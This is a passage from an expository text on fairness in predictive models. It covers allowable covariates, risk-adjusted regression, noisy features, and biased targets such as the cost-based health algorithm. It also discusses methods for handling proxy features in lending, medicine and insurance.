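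Σₗ [P(Y = 1 | A = a, L = l) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′, L = l)] × P_std(L = l).

The choice of L can change the answer completely. Suppose the following shares of patients have uncontrolled hypertension, whatever their race:

| | Better-off neighbourhood | Disadvantaged neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 20% | 40% |
| Older | 40% | 60% |

In this invented population, 70% of Black patients and 30% of white patients are younger. At every age, 70% of Black patients and 20% of white patients live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Overall, 40% of Black patients and 38% of white patients have uncontrolled hypertension, a gap of 2 points. The gap is 10 points among patients of the same age, and zero if the researcher also adjusts for neighbourhood. All three figures are correct, but they differ in what the researcher adjusts for.

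Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions*, explain why they would adjust for age but not for socioeconomic status. Black patients are often younger than white patients, and younger people control their blood pressure more easily, so the age difference masks the obstacles Black patients face. These obstacles include living in neighbourhoods with fewer pharmacies and shops that sell healthy food. Lower socioeconomic status is a main cause of these obstacles, so adjusting for it would remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

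Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that, for health outcomes, allowable covariates may include those that favour the disadvantaged group. This prevents masking, but a researcher who adjusts only for such features will nearly always find a larger disparity. Including a feature therefore requires an independent argument that it is fair.

Whether a feature is allowable also depends on the target. When the target is blood pressure control, a group difference in control is the disparity itself. But when the target is a doctor's decision to increase medication, poor control indicates clinical need, so Jackson, Hsu and colleagues treat it as allowable. In their hypothetical example, doctors increase medication 8 percentage points more often for Black patients in one arm of a trial, but the difference disappears among patients with equally well-controlled blood pressure. A hospital therefore cannot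 reuse one model's list of allowable features for a model that predicts something else.

### How adjusting for too much hides discrimination

The zero that the hypertension researcher gets after adjusting for neighbourhood is an example of what the law professor Ian Ayres calls **included-variable bias**. Ayres illustrates it with *Griggs*. Suppose a company promotes everyone with a high-school diploma and nobody without one, and that 60% of white employees but 30% of Black employees have a diploma. The gap in promotions is 30 percentage points. A regression that controls for the diploma puts the gap at zero, although the diploma requirement is what the employees are challenging.

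Many studies of discrimination nevertheless use "kitchen sink" regression, which controls for every recorded factor. Controlling for nothing is no better, since some group differences may be good reasons for different decisions. Ayres suggested including every feature but capping its weight at a justifiable level. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, object that such caps are hard to determine and defend, and propose **risk-adjusted regression** instead. It has three steps:

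1. Use all the available information, including possible proxies, to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance of default.
2. Regress the decisions on this risk and group membership alone. The weight on group membership measures how differently the decision-maker treats equally risky people.
3. Calculate how far the result could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

Jung and colleagues applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. Officers may frisk a stopped person if they believe the person has a weapon, but only 1.7% of frisks found one. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Controlling for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk reduced the gap from 13 or 14 points to 3 or 4. But among people with the same estimated risk of carrying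 a weapon, the gap was about 15 points.

The kitchen-sink estimate was low because the regression controlled for recorded reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but were poor predictors of a weapon. The risk-adjusted gap was larger than the original gap because white pedestrians, whom officers frisked less often, were more likely to carry a weapon.

One weakness of the risk estimates is that nobody knows which of the people who were not frisked had weapons. To see how much missing information might matter, Jung and colleagues removed 20 items about the circumstances of each stop and estimated the risks again. The estimates changed by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which is large relative to the overall rate of 1.7%. Even if the original estimates were wrong by that much, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points for both Black and Hispanic pedestrians.

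This method would also expose the bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, if the risk estimate includes income. But it requires an outcome that people agree on. Jung and colleagues note that college admissions officers often care about several qualities that are hard to quantify, so there may be no single risk to adjust for.

Risk adjustment also involves a judgement about which group differences are allowable, because it treats any difference in risk as legitimate, whatever caused it. If discriminatory employers have lowered a group's incomes and so raised its default rate, a lender can reject more of its members without creating a risk-adjusted gap. A lender that follows the best available risk estimate exactly will have no such gap, whichever features went into the estimate. The method is therefore better suited to checking decisions than to choosing features for the model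 that estimates risk.

### Reasons for allowing a difference

The university's most obvious defence is that its applicants chose their programmes. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that using department choice might be acceptable. They add that society may have created the wrong incentives for women, but that even so the university may not be guilty of discrimination. This defence works against the charge that the university discriminates, but it doesn't show that women have an equal chance to study a subject.

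Applicants' choices also explain only part of the gap. They explain why most women apply to the second programme, but not why that programme admits only 20% of its applicants. If both programmes admitted 40%, the same choices would produce no gap. The university decides how many places to fund, so it has to justify the different admission rates as well.

Need is a stronger reason in medicine, where a sicker patient should usually get more care even if past injustice caused the sickness. But the argument depends on how the prediction is used. Counting need helps the disadvantaged group when a hospital uses predicted illness to offer treatment, but the group pays more for being sicker when an insurer uses the same prediction to set prices. Recorded need may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues study pulse oximeters, which overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin and may therefore delay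 their treatment.

Employers and universities often justify using a feature by appealing to merit. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* failed on this ground, although Jung and colleagues accept that education may matter more in other jobs. The appeal to merit faces a harder objection when the qualification does matter. If one group attended worse schools, its members may in fact be less prepared, and an employer who accounts for this passes the disadvantage on. A defender can reply that the employer did not run the schools and needs someone who can do the work now. This defence is reasonable for an employer but weaker for universities and training schemes, which exist partly to develop ability.

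A lender will usually argue that a feature helps cause the target. Income meets this standard, while postcode in the loan graph does not. The standard rules out features that predict only through race, but it admits every real effect of past discrimination, including lower pay. It can also be too strict, since a cough does not cause pneumonia but nobody would forbid a doctor to use it in a diagnosis. A more workable version also admits effects or signs of the target, as long as their predictive value does not come only from group membership.

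These reasons can also conflict. A reviewer might want to exclude neighbourhood from a hypertension model because patients had little choice about where to live, while a doctor wants to include it because patients in some neighbourhoods need more help. They have to agree on whether a high prediction will benefit or burden the patient before they can agree on whether to use the feature.

### Who should decide

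Salimi and colleagues let the people who use their system choose the list. In their 2023 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim write that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine the list. Jackson, Hsu and colleagues recommend drawing on ethical frameworks and theories of justice. None of these is sufficient alone. Consensus may not exist, as the dispute over the Institute of Medicine's definition shows, and ethical frameworks can support different lists.

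Leaving the decision to the user is the riskiest option when the user is a lender. The lender gains from every feature that improves its predictions, while applicants are harmed by a bad judgement and may never see what the lender decided. Disparate-impact procedure handles this conflict better, because the company has to defend its practice and the people affected can propose an alternative. A lender can set up a similar process internally. Its developers would document what each feature does and how much accuracy depends on it, and people who are not responsible for the model's accuracy would make the decision.

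They should write the list, with a reason for each entry, before anyone calculates the gaps. Otherwise they can try several lists and keep the one that makes the model look fair. Where they cannot agree, they can publish results for more than one list. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* describes the choice of covariates as a value judgement and uses two different sets to compare doses between racial and ethnic groups. In the hypertension example, the gap would be 10 points if the list contained only age and zero if it also contained neighbourhood, so readers could see how much the disagreement about neighbourhood affects the result.

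## Checking that features and target measure the same thing in every group

A reviewer who accepts income as a legitimate reason for different predictions means actual income, but the model uses recorded income, which may be less accurate for some groups. For example, if an applicant became disabled in 2021, their 2018 income meets the time order condition because it came before the disability, and the relevance condition because it helps predict default. But if people who later became disabled were more likely to do casual work, and the lender's records miss casual wages, recorded income will understate what this group earned.

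Three faults can make a measurement misleading for one group:

- **Noise** is random error. It averages out to zero but makes individual records unreliable, and it may be larger in one group.
- **Systematic error** makes the recorded value too high or too low on average in one group.
- A **substitute target** is a recorded outcome that stands in for what the institution really wants to predict, as when a court uses arrests to stand in for crimes.

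Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example of systematic error in a feature. A Black and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, but police are more likely to arrest Black sellers, so the Black defendant has more arrests and gets a higher risk score. A model that also receives race can give drug arrests less weight for Black defendants, as with college attendance in Gillis's lending example. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore consider errors in features fairly easy to handle if the target is accurate. They call errors in the target "label bias" and think it may be the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Noise is also hard to correct, because it destroys information the model needs.

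### How noise weakens a feature

In an invented example, true income averages $50,000 in both groups, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The average default risk is 20%, and every extra $1,000 of true income lowers it by 0.5 percentage points. The lender's records contain random errors, which have a standard deviation of $5,000 in group P and $10,000 in group Q. A regression of default on recorded income then gives a coefficient of

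true coefficient × Var(true income) / [Var(true income) + Var(error)].

With incomes in thousands, the coefficient is 0.5 × 100/125, or 0.40 points, in group P and 0.5 × 100/200, or 0.25 points, in group Q. The coefficient shrinks because a very low recorded income is often partly a recording error, so the person's true income is probably closer to the average.

Noise also puts people in the wrong order. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the results are as follows:

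| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk per $1,000 of recorded income | 0.40 points | 0.25 points |
| Chance that the records reverse the order of two people whose true incomes differ by $10,000 | 8% | 24% |
| Share with an estimated risk below 15% | 13% | 8% |

The last row assumes that the lender uses each group's own coefficient. If the lender approves only applicants with a risk below 15%, it would approve 16% of each group with perfect records. With noisy records, group Q gets fewer loans because fewer of its safe borrowers can show that they are safe. If the limit were 25%, noise would instead raise approvals, to 92% of group Q and 87% of group P, compared with 84% of each group with perfect records. Noise therefore reduces a group's approvals mainly when the lender would reject its average applicant.

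A blind model has to use one coefficient for everyone, which is 0.31 if the groups are equally large. For an applicant with a recorded income of $30,000, the model adds 6.2 points to the average risk. The correct addition is 8 points in group P and 5 in group Q, so the blind model overstates the risk of group Q applicants with low recorded incomes and understates the risk of those with high recorded incomes.

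### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this kind of noise in VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score. They combined the credit reports of 50 million people with income data and estimates of race based on names and addresses. Nobody can observe whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid the loan, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

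The gap in AUC between groups could have come from the scoring model or from the data. To find out which, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 features from their credit reports. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight had almost no effect on the gap. The content of the credit reports mattered much more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the length and variety of people's credit histories, and in their past defaults, accounted for about half of the gap.

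The other half came mostly from people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of them had defaulted on payday loans, which traditional credit bureaus often do not record, but adding data on these loans did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that a first default is harder to predict for people whose earnings are less stable. In that case a more complete credit file would not help much, because the uncertainty is about their future earnings.

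A lower AUC also doesn't prove that a group's scores are noisier, because people are harder to rank when their true risk varies less, even with perfect records. Blattner and Nelson estimated that risk does vary less among minority applicants, so they built a statistical model of mortgage lending that separates the spread of true risk from the error in the score. They estimated that the standard deviation of the error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Equally precise scores would, by their estimate, raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing about half the gap with other applicants. The estimate depends on assumptions such as normally distributed errors and competition among lenders, but it fits the invented example, since lenders rejected most minority applicants.

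Rejection also stops people from building the credit history that would make their next score more precise. Thin files can therefore persist even if every lender treats applicants with the same score the same way.

### Family history that is missing more often for Black patients

In medical data, a missing fact often looks like a "no". A patient whose relatives had cancer may not know about it, or the doctor may not ask. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied how this affects predictions of colorectal cancer, using survey answers from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were more likely than white participants not to know whether they had a family history of cancer (7.2% vs. 4.4%). They were also less likely to report a family history of colorectal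 cancer (5.9% vs. 8.4%), although they developed the disease slightly more often over the next ten years.

Zink and colleagues then built two models that shared features including age, sex, past screening and habits such as smoking. In the blind model, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. The other model also used race and could weight family history differently for each group. It multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by only 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, it gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

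Adding race helps because "no reported family history" means something different in each group. The race-blind model had to treat it as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. With race included, Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. However, the AUC among Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. The model could correct the average risk for the group, but race did not identify which people had an unreported family history.

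Incomplete reporting probably explains less of the difference than the study suggests. Suppose family history multiplies the odds by 1.80 in both groups, and half of the Black participants with a family history do not report it. About 6% of those without a reported history would then have one. That would raise this group's odds by only about 5% and lower the measured effect of family history from 1.80 to about 1.71, still far above the observed 1.02. False reports of a family history would weaken the measured effect more. Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% confidence interval for Black participants ran from 0.75 to 1.34. Zink and colleagues found similar results after accounting for education, income and insurance, and after coding the unknown answers differently.

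Adjusting for race can improve predictions whatever causes the difference between racial groups, because the model learns that difference from who later developed cancer. An improvement therefore does not show what is wrong with the data. It also does not establish whether models in general should be given the protected attribute.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example of a substitute target comes from a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It based this prediction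 on the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and did not receive race.

The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

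The reason was that spending for the same level of need differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result, the study's most quoted, probably overstates what a better target would achieve, because the simulation left out the sicker white patients who were also below the cut-off. When they trained new models on the same data,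 Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with total cost as the target and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions.

Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

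### Why calibration did not reveal the problem

The algorithm's predictions were well calibrated for cost among both Black and white patients, so it passed a common fairness test. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and costs were also similar at other scores.

Suppose that a hospital spends $1,000 on each chronic condition of a white patient and $800 on each condition of a Black patient, and that a model predicts these costs perfectly. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both get a score of $4,000, and both go on to cost $4,000. If C is cost, N is the number of conditions, R is the score, and k is the spending per condition in group a, then

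E[C | R = r, A = a] = r, but E[N | R = r, A = a] = r / k.

The first quantity is the same in both groups, so the model is perfectly calibrated for cost, but the second differs because k differs. A calibration test compares the predictions with recorded costs, which already reflect the lower spending on Black patients. Even a perfect result therefore gives no information about need, so the reviewer has to measure need separately. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity tests would also have approved cost as a measure, because they do not check whether cost is an ethically adequate stand-in for need.

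Adding race would make this problem worse. A model that uses only the number of conditions gives every patient with five conditions the same score. With race added, it predicts $5,000 for the white patient and $4,000 for the Black patient. These predictions are more accurate for cost but less fair as a measure of need, because both patients have the same number of conditions. Race can correct a badly recorded feature, as in the cancer study, only if the target is accurate.

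A blind model can still learn a biased target if its features reveal the group. Ceccon and colleagues tested this on seven datasets by changing some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They changed only the data used to build the models and left the test data correct. Biased outcomes combined with strong proxies could do far more harm than too few members of the group in the training data. Collecting more records with the same wrong target would therefore not have fixed the hospital algorithm.

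### What followed the cost study

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that the new target reduced the bias by 86%, while NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* gives 84%. According to NIHCM, the researchers measured improvement by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

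The new target, a count of recorded conditions, may also fail to capture need fully. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, and Zink and colleagues warn that medical records can undercount illness among people with limited access to care. If so, the count has some of the same fault as cost.

In 2020, the US Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review health algorithms that use race or ethnicity, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts. To find biased targets before a hospital starts using a model, *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends that developers and hospitals, under independent audit, ask what the target measures and for whom. For the cost algorithm, they could have linked insurance claims to clinical records and compared patients' health at each score.

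### Checks on the target

A reviewer should check the target before the features, because comparing how a feature works across groups is useful only if the target means the same thing in each. The institution first has to state its goal in words, which is harder than it sounds. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 students with some training in machine learning to describe prediction tasks. In the group that chose organ transplants, some students described the task as deciding who *should* receive a transplant, and others as predicting who *would* receive one, which is all that a model trained on past transplants can predict.

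The next step is to train the same type of model, with the same features, on several plausible targets, and compare who scores above the cut-off and how well each model predicts the other targets. In the cost study, the highest-risk 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs when the model predicted cost and 12.1% when it predicted chronic conditions. The hospital would have lost some ability to find expensive patients, but the Black share of that 3% would have nearly doubled. A change this large means the choice of target needs a justification. If the groups' shares barely change, the targets may still all contain the same error.

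This comparison can sometimes be made with only part of a dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity, which compares targets by how easily a model learns them for each group. On the cost study's data, AEquity compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

If no good alternative exists, a narrower target may help. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that arrests seem to reflect who commits the offence much better for violent crime than for drug crime. They consider lending easier still, because failure to repay is the event the lender wants to predict.

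### Checks on each feature

The simplest check is to count missing values in each group. The reviewer should distinguish "no", "unknown" and "nobody asked" wherever the original records allow it. Zeros can also be ambiguous, since a patient with no recorded hospital visits may be healthy or may have had no way to get to a hospital. For credit data, the reviewer should also check the number of accounts and the length of the credit history, because a thin file can have a value in every column and still contain little information.

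The reviewer can then estimate the relation between the feature and the target separately in each group, as Zink and colleagues did with family history. A weaker relation in one group may be due to noise, less variation in the true values, or the feature mattering less in that group. Small numbers make the result uncertain, and even with about 1,100 cases, the cancer study had wide confidence intervals.

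A reviewer who has a better measurement for even a small sample can separate noise from systematic error. For each person, the reviewer subtracts the better measurement from the recorded one. The average difference in a group estimates the systematic error, and the standard deviation of the differences estimates the noise. A lender could compare stated income with tax returns in this way, and a hospital could compare pulse oximeter readings with blood tests. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that low oxygen levels that the oximeter misses are three times as common in Black patients as in white patients, which affects every model that uses the reading.

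The sample should resemble the people the model will score. If a hospital orders blood tests mainly for very sick patients, the errors it finds among them may not apply to everyone else. Broad groups can also hide differences. Blattner and Nelson put all racial and ethnic minorities into one category, so their averages cannot show whether scores are much noisier for some of these groups than for others.

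## What to do with a feature that fails

A feature can fail a reviewer's tests and still improve predictions. Education, for example, may reveal an applicant's race and also help predict their earnings. According to Sharma, lenders usually remove such a feature. Removal is sensible when the feature has no net relevance, because the model then loses only information about the group. If the feature is both revealing and relevant, the reviewer can instead coarsen or cap it, keep only the part that the attribute does not explain, or alter it with a trained correction. The developer can also train the model with the attribute and then average the attribute out.

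### One insurer, six models

Suppose a car insurer predicts each driver's annual claims, Y, from the distance they drive, X. Half the drivers are women (A = 0) and half are men (A = 1). Distance is normally distributed with variance 1 within each sex, and men drive one unit further on average. Men also claim one unit more than women who drive the same distance, so Y = X + A. The insurer measures X and Y relative to the women's averages, so either can be negative.

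| Model | Predicted claims | Gap between men and women | Mean squared error | When the insurer needs to know a driver's sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, with X and A | X + A | 2.0 | 0 | Training and prediction |
| Blind model | 1.2X + 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.20 | Never |
| Trained with A, then averaged | X + 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | Training |
| Blind model, X coarsened to high or low | 2.09 or −0.09 | 0.83 | 0.82 | Never |
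| Only the part of X that A does not explain | X − A + 1 | 0 | 1.00 | Training and prediction |
| No X and no A | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | Never |

The full model's gap of 2.0 has two equal parts. Men drive one unit further, and they cost one unit more at the same distance. Averaging keeps the first part and removes the second. The blind model keeps the first part, but it also retains 0.2 of the second because distance partly reveals a driver's sex.

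The size of this extra 0.2 comes from the best straight-line guess of A from X. Its slope is

Cov(A, X) / Var(X) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.

The variance of X is 1.25, of which 1 is the variance within each sex and 0.25 comes from the difference between the two averages. A model without A replaces A with a guess based on X, which is 0.4 + 0.2X, so the coefficient of X rises from 1 to 1.2.

A woman with X = 2 has claims that cost 2, but most people who drive that far are men. The blind model therefore adds 0.8 for the chance that she is a man and predicts 2.8. Averaging adds 0.5 for every driver and predicts 2.5 for her.

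The smaller gap does not help women as a group in this example. Their claims average 0, but they pay an average of 0.4 under the blind model and 0.5 under averaging. Averaging stops the insurer from charging a woman more because she drives as far as a typical man, but it increases the subsidy from women to men.

### Capping and coarsening

Sharma suggests that a lender could cap the length of credit history, because a very long history reveals age. Suppose 20% of applicants are 62 or older, and 40% of them have a history of more than 40 years, compared with 1% of younger applicants. Then 91% of the people with such a history are 62 or older. If the lender records every history above 15 years as 15, and 90% of older and 45% of younger applicants reach that cap, then 33% of the people recorded at the cap are 62 or older.

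The model then can't distinguish a history of 16 years from one of 40. That could hurt the older applicants, since the Federal Reserve found that a long history was an especially good sign among people of the same age.

Coarsening works best when the detail that reveals a protected attribute is separate from the detail that is useful for prediction. In the Adult census data, a reviewer could merge "husband" and "wife" into "spouse", which keeps the information that someone is married. But 89% of the people in the merged category would be men, so the merged feature could still reveal sex, and the reviewer has to test it as well.

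If the insurer replaces distance with "above average" or "below average", it loses too much accuracy for too little benefit. The mean squared error quadruples, while the part of the gap that comes from revealing the driver's sex falls only from 0.20 to 0.15. The whole gap falls from 1.2 to 0.83, but mostly because the model has lost information about distance. Coarse information can also hide the people who deserve a better score, as in Corbett-Davies and Goel's example of a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone.

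### Keeping the part that the attribute does not explain

The insurer gets this part, called the **residual**, by subtracting the average distance for the driver's sex from the driver's own distance. A woman who drives one unit more than the average woman then gets the same prediction as a man who drives one unit more than the average man. The gap disappears, and the error is half what it would be without any information about distance.

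But a woman and a man who both have X = 1 get predictions of 2 and 1, although their actual costs are 1 and 2. Residuals remove the whole group difference in a feature, including any part that is relevant to the target. They make more sense when the difference is an error in the records. If a lender's data understate one group's income and the true averages are equal, subtracting each group's recorded average corrects the error.

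Subtracting averages also leaves any difference in spread between the sexes. If men's distances varied much more than women's, an extreme residual would probably belong to a man. The insurer could divide each residual by the standard deviation for that person's sex, as Silva does in an example with normally distributed features.

Level 3 of counterfactual fairness uses residuals of this kind. They are counterfactually fair only if each person's residual would stay the same if that person belonged to the other group, which no data can confirm. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* therefore develops ways to calculate how unfair such a model becomes when hidden common causes make the assumed causal graph wrong.

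### Altering the feature with a trained correction

Sharma's method does not use the attribute at prediction time. A second model, the adjuster, takes a person's other features and returns a number, which the lender adds to the feature that failed. The developer trains the adjuster to lower the largest group share in any range of the feature, which is the quantity in Sharma's proxy test, while keeping the corrections small. A weight, λ, sets the penalty on large corrections, so a smaller λ gives larger ones.

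Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Education had failed the proxy test for people recorded as "some other race alone", at a threshold of 0.28. Removing it lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. These are the results when the adjuster was a neural network:

| Version of education | Largest group share | AUC gain over removal | Share of the gain kept |
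|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0.291 | 0.0100 | 98% |
| Corrected, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Corrected, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Corrected, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 | 11% |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 | 0% |

The weakest correction failed the test. The three stronger ones passed and kept 51% to 89% of the gain, far more than random noise did for a similar reduction. But in absolute terms, the method saved at most about 0.009 of AUC. On synthetic data, where the revealing feature was a stronger predictor, the neural network kept 68% to 88% of a gain of 0.042 to 0.051.

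These figures don't establish that the model can learn less about race, because the correction depends only on other features, which the prediction model also receives. A flexible enough model can therefore work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature. If the correction were a linear function of the other features and the prediction model were an ordinary linear regression, the predictions would be the same as before the correction. Some of the accuracy that the method keeps may come from undoing the correction.

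Like the proxy test, the method deals with one feature at a time, so passing the test is weak evidence that anything has changed. A lender who uses the method should therefore compare the model's predictions for each group before and after the correction.

### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning every contentious variable. They illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, cite this work as a forerunner of their own approach, which has three steps:

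1. Train a model on the features and the protected attribute.
2. For each person, calculate the prediction for every value of the attribute while keeping the features the same.
3. Average these predictions, with the same weights for everyone.

If μ(x, a) is the full model's prediction, the blind price and the averaged price are

μ(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) P(a | x) and μ*(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) P*(a).

The blind model and the averaged model differ only in their weights. The blind model weights each group by the chance that a person with features x belongs to it, while the averaged model uses fixed weights P*(a), usually each group's share of all customers. Averaging removes the influence of a pure proxy without anyone having to identify the proxy first. In the loan example with two postcodes, where postcode matters only because it reveals race, averaging gives everyone a risk of 7.5%.

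*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two prices are equal when the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) calls a model of this kind free of discrimination. That is a narrow use of the word, because the features may differ greatly between groups. Averaging leaves the insurer with a gap of 1.0 that comes from distance alone, and someone still has to decide whether to allow it.

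If the model has only one feature, averaging also doesn't change who gets a scarce place, because the blind and averaged predictions both rise with distance and so rank drivers in the same order. Averaging does change prices and decisions based on a fixed cut-off. In a model with several features, it can also change the ranking, because X loses weight relative to the others.

The averaged prices may also not cover the insurer's costs. Suppose half of drivers are men, and 80% of men and 20% of women own a fast car. Men with fast cars cost $300 a year and everyone else costs $100, so the average cost is $180. With equal weights on men and women, the price is $200 for a fast car and $100 for any other, which brings in only $150 per driver. Lindholm and colleagues allow other weights, including ones that make total premiums equal total costs. In this example, however, the weight on men would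 have to be 80%, which gives the same prices as the blind model. The insurer could instead keep equal weights and raise every premium by a fifth.

The method also needs an estimate for every combination of features and group. In the example of two credit unions that each serve only one group, there are no data on how a member of group Q at the first union would repay, so the model's estimate for that combination is a guess. Averaging is therefore least reliable for the features that reveal the group most completely.

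Insurers often do not know the protected attributes of all their customers. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that predicts claims for every group at once and fills in missing attributes during training. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the attribute was known for everyone. When many attributes were missing, it was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records.

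*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) instead changes the probabilities behind each price to remove the price's sensitivity to the protected attribute. In its example, the resulting premium for the riskiest policyholders exceeded even the full model's premium for men, the higher-risk group. So two methods with similar aims can produce quite different prices for the same person.

### Legal exposure

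Removal, capping and coarsening carry the least risk of a disparate treatment claim, because the model does not receive the attribute. They can still leave a gap that leads to a disparate impact claim. Residuals carry the most risk of a disparate treatment claim, because the insurer has to ask for each driver's sex and then charges a man and a woman different prices for driving the same distance.

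Averaging and trained corrections fall between these because they use the attribute only during training, so two people with the same features get the same prediction. Sharma notes, however, that no one has definitively established whether US law permits this use of demographic data. European rules forbid insurers to use gender as a rating factor, and averaging is meant to follow the purpose of such rules as well as their wording.

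Some legal scholars want the law to move towards these methods. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, suggest that regulators could require models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, argue that excluding race and everything correlated with it is unlikely to work, because nearly all inputs correlate with race. They also dispute the mainstream view that any use of a protected characteristic violates the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the US Constitution that restricts government discrimination.

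### The case for using the attribute

All of these options assume that predictions should not depend on the protected attribute itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel disagree and recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where they help, and then applying the same risk threshold to everyone.

Their main example is sex in predictions of violent crime. Suppose a court detains defendants whose risk is above 20%. Among people with one kind of criminal record, the risk is 24% for men and 12% for women, and with another kind it is 30% and 14%. If half the people with each record are men, a model that isn't given sex estimates 18% for the first record and 22% for the second. The court then releases everyone with the first record, including men whose risk is 24%, and detains everyone with the second, including women whose risk is 14%. A model that is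 given sex avoids both errors.

Corbett-Davies and Goel say that applying a single threshold to accurate risk estimates maximises a natural measure of welfare for every group. Some members of a group can still be worse off, such as the men with the first record, who were free under the blind model and are now in jail. The benefit to men as a group is calculated by weighing the crimes that the court prevents against the harm of detention. The argument is stronger when accuracy directly benefits the person being assessed, as when a doctor chooses a treatment.

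Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for exceptions. A bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups, and a college might want a diverse class because diversity benefits all its students. Their argument also requires an accurate target, which the hospital algorithm lacked because it predicted cost.

The main moral objection, which better predictions do not answer, is that group membership is weak evidence about an individual. In the insurer's example, A accounts for the remaining cost exactly, but in reality many men drive more safely than the average woman. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an insurer charges these men more anyway. Bans on the practice reflect a judgement that people should not pay for the average behaviour of their sex.

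### The dominance result

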